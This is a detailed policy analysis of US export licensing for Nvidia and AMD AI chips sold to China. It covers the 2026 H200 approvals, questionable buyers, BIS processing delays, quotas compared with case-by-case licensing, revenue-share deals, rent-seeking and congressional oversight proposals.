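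Defenders of the licensing system can also point out that reviewers did not simply approve what companies asked for. Alibaba received 75,000 chips out of about 950,000 requested, or 8%, according to Eastland and Ford. That is a severe cut, though perhaps less severe than it looks. In March, The Business Times described 75,000 as less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had privately told Nvidia they wanted, which suggests that Alibaba wanted far fewer than 950,000. Some of the requests for Alibaba may have overlapped, or asked for more than it expected to buy. The chips that BIS had not approved by 11 May were not necessarily refused either, since some applications may still have been under review.

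Bloomberg's Eastland and Ford report that three other buyers, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, received everything they had requested. J News Network, in an article bylined to an automated reporter, reports that Nvidia applied in December to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s. The two accounts conflict unless Nvidia later replaced that application with a smaller one. Eastland and Ford are the better source, but a cut from 445,000 would mean that reviewers had been strict with more than one company.

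The 50% limit is a stronger reply, because it caps the total no matter how many buyers pass review. To ship all 879,868 chips, Nvidia and AMD would have had to ship about 1.76 million of the same models to American customers. AMD's approvals for Tencent, ByteDance and DiDi alone cover about 225,000 chips, which would have required 450,000 American sales of the MI325X. The cap would quite possibly have stopped some of the approved sales, but only BIS and the companies have the figures needed to tell.

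There may also have been a limit on the total. The Business Times reported in March that President Trump's team had earlier set a limit of a million chips for China. If that limit still applied in May, the approvals had used 88% of it. BIS approved more buyers after that, and about two dozen companies had clearance by the autumn, but the released totals stop at 11 May.

Officials had a legal cap that depended on American sales and, by these reports, an informal total and a standard maximum per customer. The simple version of the accumulation argument, which assumes that nobody is counting, is therefore wrong about this case. A better criticism is that officials never published the informal numbers or explained why that much compute in China was acceptable. When BIS set quotas in 2025, it had to publish the figures in advance and give reasons for them, so critics could argue about them before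 anyone had bought a chip.

### How closely did officials look at the buyers?

Critics say the reviews in 2026 were too weak to catch buyers that should not have had any chips.

Dhar reports, citing the committee's release, that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. As sellers, they had an obvious reason to call their own sales safe. If every application had the same rating, reviewers would have needed other evidence to tell a risky buyer from a safe one.

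Two of the companies that passed review, New Matrix and Maginfra, have attracted the most suspicion, and Mast called both "fake companies". Officials had cleared them to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. New York Times reporters found their offices in China empty, and nobody at the sites had heard of either company. New Matrix was less than two years old, and its owners had ties to a private equity fund that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Two analysts who examined the corporate records thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund.

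This doesn't prove that anyone diverted a chip. A new company can have an empty office for innocent reasons, and Nvidia delivered so few H200s that these two companies may never have handled any. But a reviewer who searched the blacklist for the name New Matrix would presumably have found nothing. To learn more, the reviewer would have had to look into the owners or visit the address, both of which reporters did.

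The timing of the Pentagon's listings complicates the argument about military ties. All four buyers that the committee named are on a Pentagon list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies received more than 30% of the approved chips, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But Eastland and Ford point out that only Tencent was formally on the list when officials approved the sales. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, soon withdrew that list, and named them again in June.

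The criticism is therefore strongest for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025 and accounts for 17% of the approved chips. For the other three, reviewers had at least a warning in February. The January rule excludes military users and companies on several other government lists, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list, so officials could decide how much weight to give it.

Another application shows how much licensing depends on reviewers knowing who is behind a buyer. In April, Nvidia asked to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, which Dhar links to Megaspeed, a company now under criminal investigation for possible chip smuggling. New Century's ownership traces partly to an investment firm controlled by a sister of Alice Huang, the executive at the centre of the Megaspeed case. An official would have had to trace the connection through several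 companies and a family relationship. Nvidia said it "did not and will not" ship an H200 to New Century or anyone else linked to Megaspeed.

Reviewers may also have been under pressure. Kessler pushed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia, by contrast, said that the review and licensing process had taken more than half a year, and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts could be true if officials started slowly and then hurried to finish. AMD said that it complied with the law and had rigorous procedures of its own.

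The Commerce Department replied that several agencies deliberate over each license decision, and that the January rule added significant security requirements that applicants must meet to avoid the presumption of denial. It also presented the release of the records as evidence of its openness with Congress, although the committee chair had to use his legal authority to make them public. The requirements are stricter than a simple count of chips would be, but most of them rely on what the exporter and its customer tell the government. Neither the department nor Nvidia has explained how New Matrix passed.

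## Which method is faster?

A standing quota is faster for a buyer whose purchase fits under the limit and needs no individual review. That buyer can order immediately, while the average US export licence took 62 days in 2025. But officials often review purchases under a quota too, and a buyer who arrives after the quota is full may wait far longer than a licence applicant.

### The path of a licence application

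An exporter applies online, and BIS registers the application by entering it in its processing system. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the export regulations on licence processing, officials have 90 calendar days from registration to decide the application or refer it to the President. Time spent fixing errors that prevent registration doesn't count. If BIS later returns the application as incomplete, the exporter has to reapply and the 90 days start again.

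The 90 days are the sum of eight deadlines:

| Stage | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application, then decides it or refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The Defense, Energy and State departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
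| That committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| The board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

Few applications lead to a formal dispute between departments. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases in fiscal 2023, or 1.6% of the applications BIS processed, and only 45 went further, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. A department that gives no reasoned recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection. The limit for the whole process is 90 days, but Congress included a non-binding goal of 30 days in the export control statute, according to CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 50*.

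An application can also take more than 90 days without breaking the limit, because the count pauses while the exporter answers questions, officials check the buyer's identity and reliability abroad, or a foreign government considers a request for assurances. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* records only 54 checks abroad completed before shipment that year, too few to explain a general slowdown.

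Reviewers in other departments may lack information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS kept its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few of these reviewers could open. Some recommended denying an application just to trigger the dispute process, where they would learn more about the application.

The last possible delay is at BIS, which has no separate deadline for final approval once the departments agree. An exporter does not automatically get a licence if officials have not decided by day 90.

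### How long applications take

BIS publishes an average processing time for all the goods it licenses, including firearms and aircraft parts. Figures for chips come from industry. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Transport Topics, reports processing times that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) collected from its members. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* presents a survey of technology exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* presents a survey by the US-China Business Council, a group of American companies that do business in China.

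| Source | Goods covered | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | All | Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 applications, average of 38 days |
| BIS | All | 2024 | Average of 60 days |
| BIS | All | 2025 | About 30,500 applications, average of 62 days |
| SIA, in Transport Topics | Chips sold to allied countries | First half of 2025 | Average of 76 days |
| CSIS | Technology; about two-thirds of firms were in semiconductors | January to March 2026 | 56% of firms reported averages above 180 days |
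| Zheng | Several industries | July 2026 | 66% of companies had licences pending for at least three months |

The official average processing time is a poor guide to how long chip applications take. About half of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for military equipment, spacecraft and firearms that the State Department used to control. Applications to sell to China have also long taken more time than others. In 2022 they averaged about 77 days, compared with 40 for all cases, according to testimony quoted by the South China Morning Post.

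Very long waits for chips are therefore compatible with an average of 62 days. If 2,000 of the 30,500 applications in 2025 had taken 200 days each, the others would have needed to average only 52 days. The official figure also covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so it excludes any that officials hold indefinitely.

Bloomberg called SIA's 76 days roughly double the 38 days of 2023. SIA's figure covers only chips, while the 2023 figure covers all goods, so the comparison doesn't show how much chip licensing slowed down. A person familiar with BIS's operations said exporters need a licence to send chips to allied countries only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, so SIA's figure may largely reflect unusual cases.

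CSIS received 31 substantive responses, nearly all from large companies. It distributed the survey through three trade associations whose members want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. Only 27 companies appear in its breakdown of waiting times by market, so the 56% figure may represent just 15 companies. Each company also counts equally, however many applications it filed. Still, only 22% reported an average wait within the 90-day limit, and it would take a lot of bias to produce that result if most chip exporters were getting licences on time.

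The US-China Business Council's survey also had 31 respondents, in technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare. The council asked about pending licences, so a company with one slow application and fifty quick ones would count among the 66%. In the same survey, 31% had licences pending for one to two years, while 56% said that comparable applications took one to three months before the current administration.

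### How large is the backlog?

BIS's annual reports do not give the number of applications waiting for a decision, but Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives an estimate:

pending cases = arrivals per day × average days per case

If 100 applications arrive each day and each takes 38 days, about 3,800 will be pending at any time. Using the number BIS processed in place of the number that arrived gives:

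2023: 37,943 ÷ 365 × 38 ≈ 3,950 pending

2025: 30,500 ÷ 365 × 62 ≈ 5,180 pending

The backlog was thus about 30% larger in 2025, even though BIS processed a fifth fewer applications. These figures cover all goods.

Little's law assumes that applications leave the queue about as fast as they join it, which probably wasn't true in 2025. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed roughly 25% fewer applications than in 2024, while another person said the number submitted fell by only 15%. If both figures are right, and BIS kept up with demand in 2024, it received about 34,600 applications in 2025 and processed about 30,500. The backlog would have grown by about 4,100, so the estimate for 2025 is more likely too low than too high.

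Better data would settle which method is faster. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the number of applications received and processed. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker, House bill H.R. 8289 would require the Commerce Department to report quarterly to Congress on how many applications are at each stage, with average and median times by country and type of good.

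### Licensing, staffing or policy?

The 2023 average of 38 days is a reasonable estimate of how long the procedure takes under ordinary conditions, and it is close to the 39 days the rules allow for an undisputed application. On that basis, about 24 of the 62 days in 2025 came from something other than the basic procedure.

The average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so the staff losses and policy changes of 2025 can't explain the whole increase. Harder cases may explain some of the earlier rise, since the United States had tightened its controls on both China and Russia. In January 2024, a BIS official acknowledged delays in chip licensing and said that most of the problems were fixed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024). Staffing was also tight by then. GAO found that the part of BIS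 that handles licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while annual applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, increasing the workload from about 114 applications per position to 174.

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, after 2024, according to Transport Topics. Nearly a fifth of the licensing side's 218 employees had left by spring 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers, and ten of its twelve most senior posts had changed hands. If BIS replaced nobody, the remaining 175 or so employees would have processed about 174 applications each in 2025, the same as in 2023. The loss of staff could therefore explain the whole fall in output.

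Other things could also help explain the fall since 2023. The government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, or 12% of the year. If BIS had processed nothing during that time, the shutdown would explain about 60% of the fall, but BIS describes only a slowdown. Exporters also submitted fewer applications.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Bloomberg reported that soon after the Trump administration took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing temporarily, and that the pause was still in effect in March 2025. SIA told its members in February 2025 that it had heard of no formal hold, but that officers had put some licences on hold while the acting head of BIS reviewed them for "policy alignment", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025).

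Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, has since insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, and his predecessors rarely looked at individual ones. Former officials complained to CBS News of "micromanaging" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). The person familiar with BIS's operations agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog.

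Policy probably matters most for sales to China. In the CSIS survey, companies with China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, and several said their applications seemed stuck at final approval while BIS's leaders decided on a policy. The others numbered only seven, and Chinese cases may need more scrutiny, but 210 days is far above the 2022 average of 77. Hiring more officers would not release an application that their superiors had decided to hold. Leaders can also speed up applications, as Kessler reportedly tried to do with those for the H200.

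The ordinary procedure seems to account for roughly the first 40 days of a wait, or longer when the buyer is Chinese. Staffing and policy choices are more likely to cause waits of six months or more, though the public figures don't distinguish between them. The workload is set to grow because the November 2026 rule on remote access added licence requirements for several countries and some data centres, according to Holland & Knight. BIS received 23% more money for fiscal 2026, but most of the increase was for enforcement.

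### When a rule is worth writing

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) why it can make sense to settle a question in advance. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide beforehand what it forbids. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides in each case what was excessive. A quota is a rule in this sense, while case-by-case licensing resembles a standard, except that officials decide before the sale goes ahead.

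Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, since somebody has to research and resolve the details for every case it will cover. But a standard takes more work to apply, because officials repeat some of that research each time and applicants pay lawyers to predict the result. Rules therefore save work overall when similar cases come up often. If cases are rare or differ widely, much of the work of writing a rule is spent on situations that never arise.

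The rule becomes cheaper once the number of cases exceeds:

N = (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) ÷ (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule)

Suppose a chip quota costs $10 million to design and a licensing policy costs $2 million. Each order then costs officials and companies $12,000 under licensing and $2,000 under the quota. These numbers are invented, but they give:

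N = $8,000,000 ÷ $10,000 = 800 orders

BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year under its January 2026 rule on sales to China. At that rate, a quota would take eight years to save as much time as it took to set up, and the United States has never gone that long without changing its AI chip rules.

Including the cost of waiting greatly changes the result. An order for 5,000 H200s at $30,000 each is worth $150 million. If delay costs the parties 10% of that value per year, a 62-day wait costs about $2.5 million, and a quota that removed the wait would pay for itself by the fourth such order.

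Mistakes can be just as expensive. Suppose that one order in 50 would end in diversion, that a licensing officer would catch it and a quota would not, and that each case of diversion does $200 million of harm. The quota then adds $4 million to the expected cost of every order, which is more than it saves, so it never breaks even. Nobody knows the cost of diversion, so the formula isn't enough to choose between the two methods, but it shows that paperwork matters little for large chip orders. There are more small orders, and each can do less harm, which is a good argument for exempting them up to a fixed amount and reviewing the large ones.

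### What a quota does not speed up

Officials need time to set a quota and more time to change it. The Commerce Department took 18 months to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would. Meanwhile, the quota goes out of date because newer chips use it up sooner.

Exporters who are unsure which controls apply to a product can ask BIS to classify it. BIS is supposed to answer within 14 days, but in fiscal 2023 it took 201 days on average. A quota measured in TPP would still raise these questions whenever a new chip came out.

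A quota doesn't remove the need to vet buyers either. Under the Diffusion Rule, most large purchases within a country's allocation would still have required a licence application. A presumption of approval might have shortened the debate between departments, but the application would have joined the same queue. Officials have 30 days to vet a prospective validated end user, but that clock also stops while they wait for information, according to CustomsMobile. Validation saves time only on later orders, so it helps only buyers who order often. Between 2007, when the programme began, and late 2023, validated companies in China and India received about 3,300 shipments without individual licences.

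Under a quota, buyers wait longest if they arrive just after it runs out. Suppose buyers in one country had wanted a steady 40,000 H100s a year from January 2025, but the Diffusion Rule's allocation had limited them to about 50,000 over three years. They would have used it up by the end of March 2026. A buyer who arrived the next day would have waited at least 640 days, until January 2028. Even if a new allocation had then supplied everyone at once, the average wait per chip over the three years would have been about 187 days, three times the average for a licence in 2025. Doubling the allocation to 100,000 would have cut that average to about 15 days.

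## Who gains discretion under each method, and how is it used?

Case-by-case licensing gives officials discretion over every sale. Under a quota, most sales need no individual decision, and discretion belongs to whoever sets the totals, sorts countries into groups and grants exceptions. These decisions are rarer, but each one affects far more chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS could have freed Polish companies from a national limit of about 50,000 H100s just by adding Poland to its list of favoured allies.

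Exceptions also restore some of the discretion that a quota removes. BIS would have decided which companies to validate and whether a government's assurances were good enough to double its country's allocation, so the largest purchases would still have depended on individual decisions.

Under licensing regimes, officials make judgements about whole countries. The United States justified BIS's November 2026 licence requirements for Thailand and four other countries by saying that all five had "an unacceptable risk of diversion", according to The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026). Even a reputable Thai company now needs a licence because of how officials assess Thailand.

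Four departments formally share the power to license chips, but since 2025 the biggest decisions about China have been made at a higher level, and President Trump personally negotiated the terms for two of Nvidia's chips. Other officials can sometimes stop a sale. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and several colleagues blocked Nvidia's attempt to sell China a cut-down chip from its newer Blackwell generation, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. Officials have found it harder to make a reluctant Commerce Department act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible smuggling. Asked about the delay, he replied that "Commerce has the pen and BIS has the pen".

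### The case for discretion

If an intelligence agency learns something new in May, a licensing officer can use it to refuse the next shipment or to approve it with conditions tailored to the buyer. A quota fixed in January does not reflect that information.

Case-by-case licensing lets officials attach conditions to individual sales, as they did with ByteDance. *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that by early February 2026 the United States had been willing for about two weeks to let the company buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted a requirement to check customers that was meant to keep the chips from China's military. Under a plain quota, officials would only have had to check whether ByteDance was within its limit. The licences also limited each approved customer to 75,000 chips, Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*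 reported in May.

Officials can also correct a mistake more easily than Congress can. In 1998 Congress reclassified commercial communications satellites as munitions, which put them under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the measure calls it a mistake and cites it as an argument against new chip legislation.

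But the ability to react quickly helps little if officials don't use it. Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips at least three times in 2026, in May, August and November, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler resisted. Caputo and Curi (2026) first reported this for Axios in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* adds that Lutnick warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war with China. CBS News found that BIS went a whole year without adding any company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for the first time since 2008. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* also cites insiders who said department leaders had stalled dozens of investigations involving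 Nvidia chips. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false".

Most of these accounts come from anonymous officials, some of whom were on the losing side of an argument inside the government, but the year without additions is on the public record. Avoiding a trade war may also be a good reason to hold back, and discretion lets officials weigh such risks. But nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had weighed the risk or neglected the case.

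### Approvals as bargaining leverage

An official who can refuse a sale can also ask for something in return for approving it. In August 2025, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he wanted 20% of the company's revenue from selling its H20 chip to China. According to Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, Huang countered with 15%, which became the agreed share. AMD also agreed to pay 15%. White House technology staff had not vetted Trump's demand to Nvidia.

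Semafor first reported in December 2025 that Trump would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a higher surcharge, of 25% (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). A year later, Huang told lawmakers that Trump had started at 50%, Huang had suggested 15%, and Trump had settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At that level of sales, the difference between 50% and 25% is $600 million a quarter.

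The government then needed a lawful way to collect the money, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned the company that it could not legally just hand over profits, according to a statement by Representative Gregory Meeks in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. The administration settled on the 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

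The tariff appears in a general proclamation but was written around two products. According to Mondaq (2026), it covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, or a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The H200 fits the first set of ranges and AMD's MI325X fits the second. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

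Critics object to the payments because they give the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of the H20 deal, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." A payment doesn't make the buyer any safer, so a sale that is too dangerous to allow without one is probably still too dangerous with a 25% payment. The payments are easier to defend if the security risk is small and the main question is who should profit from a scarce permission.

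### The Gulf agreements and the March 2026 draft

The Gulf agreements combined security conditions with investment. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI framework under which the UAE agreed to tighten its protections against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the UAE had accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade.

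Counted as Nvidia GB300s, 35,000 chips have a TPP of 2.1 billion, so each company could buy more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country over three years. It is harder to say what the UAE got in return for its $1.4 trillion investment pledge. A May 2025 White House fact sheet, cited in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026), describes the money as "previously committed". The UAE had made the pledge before the framework existed, so it can't simply have been made in exchange for the November licences.

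In March 2026 the Commerce Department came close to turning this kind of bargain into a worldwide rule. Bloomberg reported on 5 March that BIS was drafting a system in which the size of a purchase would determine how closely officials examined it:

| Purchase | Approximate H100-equivalents | Reported treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 GB300s | Up to 3,800 | A limited exemption, probably with conditions |
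| Above about 1,000 | Above 3,800 | Approval from the US government before applying for a licence |
| More than 200,000 for one company | More than 758,000 | Security assurances from the host government, and matching investment in American AI |

The thresholds would have placed more demands on a buyer of 300,000 chips than on a buyer of 3,000, but unlike quotas, they would not have set a fixed limit. If officials had set the required investment separately for each country, a government could not have worked out in advance what its data centre would cost.

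Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, said the draft could help stop the technology from spreading. But he called its licence requirements "overly broad" and said they raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The Biden administration's own rule also required licences worldwide, so breadth alone doesn't distinguish the draft from it. The investment condition is a better target for criticism, because investing in another data centre in Texas does nothing to protect the exported chips, whereas removing Huawei equipment from the data centre that houses them arguably does.

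Other critics thought the draft was too restrictive. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect Trump's policy of encouraging exports of American AI. Nvidia and AMD shares fell about 2% on the day of the Bloomberg report. By 13 March, the White House budget office's website listed the draft as withdrawn.

Governments can bargain with published rules too. Timura and Toussaint recount that in September 2025 BIS extended its trade restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the rule after trade talks between Trump and China's president. The reversal was public, so every exporter knew about it, but allies find it hard to plan around a policy that changes this often. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American inconsistency gives allies a reason not to depend too heavily on American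 technology.

### Who shaped the H200 conditions?

The January 2026 rule set out what exporters had to certify, but officials settled many details in individual licences, and applicants could negotiate them.

Semafor reported that Teter joined a call that month with more than a dozen officials working on the terms. He told them he had discussed the issue in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and said of the president, "He wants this to go fast". He said a requirement to identify cloud customers before shipping was a deal-killer. The terms would also have required sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which reproduces much of the Semafor report.

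The Chinese buyers also had input on the conditions. Kessler sent Teter the proposed security conditions in early 2026, and Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then presented the companies' position on a call with several US agencies. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's chair opposes the sales, but the Commerce Department did not deny that the process happened, and defended it. It was unclear whether officials adopted any of the edits, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

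The department said that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions directly with applicants, and that the resulting conditions were "lengthy and robust". BIS added that four departments approve the final versions. This defence has some merit, because a condition protects nobody if a cloud company can't carry it out, and the company is likely to know that before the officials do. But Alibaba and ByteDance also had an interest in weaker conditions, and nobody who wanted stronger ones could see the draft. Companies lobby just as hard when BIS invites public comments on a rule, but their opponents can read the comments and answer them.

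Access to officials was also unequal. The export lawyers Timura and Toussaint wrote in January 2026 that BIS had cut back communication between its staff and industry, while one of CBS News' sources said that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. Timura and Toussaint advised exporters that they might get previously unavailable permissions by linking their sales to the administration's priorities, such as getting other countries to adopt American AI. A large company with a lobbying office can do this more easily than a small one.

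### Rent-seeking

The economist Anne Krueger explained why valuable permissions attract this kind of effort in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She studied governments that limited imports and issued licences for the quantity allowed. The limit made imported goods scarce, so licence holders could buy them at the world price and sell them at home for more. The difference is a rent, which is income from holding the permission rather than from producing anything.

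Businesses spent money and effort to get licences. Where governments handed them out in proportion to factory capacity, companies built factories they didn't need. Others hired agents to lobby officials or paid bribes, and people competed for the government jobs that attracted the bribes. Krueger put the rents from all the controls she examined in India at 7.3% of national income in 1964. She estimated that import licences alone created rents worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968.

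Economists had usually measured the cost of a trade restriction by the trade it prevented. Krueger added the resources that people used up in competing for the trade that remained:

total cost = value of the lost trade + resources spent competing for permissions

If anyone can enter the contest, competitors will keep spending until they have used up roughly the whole rent.

Suppose a Chinese company would pay $40,000 for an H200 that sells for $30,000. Permission to buy 75,000 of them is then worth $750 million. If three companies compete for one such permission with equal chances, each could rationally spend up to $250 million trying to win it, and together they might spend the entire $750 million.

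This sum is the same whether the permission is a licence or a share of a quota. The import licences Krueger studied were mostly shares of a fixed total, so her argument applies to quotas at least as well as to case-by-case licensing. The methods differ in when companies compete and what they spend money on. Companies can lobby over each licence application, but under a quota they lobby hardest while officials are choosing the totals and country groups, and again at each review. Allocating a quota first come, first served encourages companies to order early, while dividing it by existing capacity encourages them to build data centres just to qualify. Competing for validated status under the Diffusion Rule would have been less wasteful, because companies would have spent the money on guards and security systems that were somewhat useful in themselves.

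Revenue shares leave companies less to gain from lobbying, and the payments transfer money to the government without using up resources. In the example, a 25% levy on a $30,000 chip takes $7,500 of the $10,000 rent, leaving $2,500 to lobby for. But a levy works best at a fixed rate that applies to everyone, because companies will spend money trying to lower a negotiable one.

Nvidia's known spending on influence is small relative to its chip sales. Senator Jim Banks said that the company spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. The New Republic reported that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project before the H200 approval, though the timing doesn't show that the gift influenced the decision. Together these sums come to $30 million, about 1% of one quarter's H200 sales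 to China, so Krueger's prediction that competitors spend the whole rent trying to win it does not seem to hold here. The losses from a bad decision about who gets the chips could be far larger than the amount spent lobbying for it.

### Can anyone check the officials?

Published criteria limit officials more tightly under a quota than under case-by-case licensing. If BIS publishes a limit of 790 million TPP and then licenses 900 million, anyone with the total can see that it broke its own rule. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter that meets every condition is only guaranteed a review, and officials can still refuse the licence or add conditions without contradicting anything they have published. Officials have similar discretion over exceptions to a quota. Outsiders could have compared Poland's licensed total with its allocation, but they would have struggled to tell why BIS validated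 one company and turned down another.

Disclosure to Congress helps most with confidential licences, because quotas are already public when they are published. The House committee released licence records on 19 November 2026 that covered approvals up to 11 May, so the public learned of even the latest ones about six months afterwards. Release also depends on who runs the committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their incoming chairs have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip exports.

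The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review certain AI chip sales before the Commerce Department licenses them. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025 and modelled it on congressional review of arms sales. It covered chips at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), and would have ended existing licences for countries of concern, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. The department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution in that time, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

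Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, objected that the bill would take control of chip exports away from Trump, and that a Democratic House leader could use it to "greenlight sales" to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). She is wrong about the second point, because the bill would let Congress block a licence officials wanted to grant but not grant one they had refused. She probably overstates the loss of control too, since a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. When Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2019, Trump vetoed them and the sales went ahead. The 30 days' notice may matter more than the power to block, since officials would have to defend a sale while they could still change it. BIS expected about 100 applications a year under its January rule, so Congress would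 receive at most about two notices a week.

Banks got a version of the bill into the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it before it becomes law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this will probably happen.

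Eastland describes the measure as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, with limits on remote access. A ban would remove officials' discretion over those chips. Officials could keep deciding H200 applications one at a time, because the H200 is a generation older. The final text, which negotiators had not released by 4 December, would determine whether Congress still gets 30 days' notice of those applications.

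Congress already has a comparable power over published quotas. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can reject a new regulation by joint resolution, again subject to a veto. The act excludes decisions about particular parties, so it doesn't cover individual licences.

Courts do little to limit discretion under either method. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, and a published quota at least gives it a written rule to challenge. But a company has to want to sue, and Nvidia and AMD, the obvious companies to challenge the revenue shares, preferred to pay and sell the chips.

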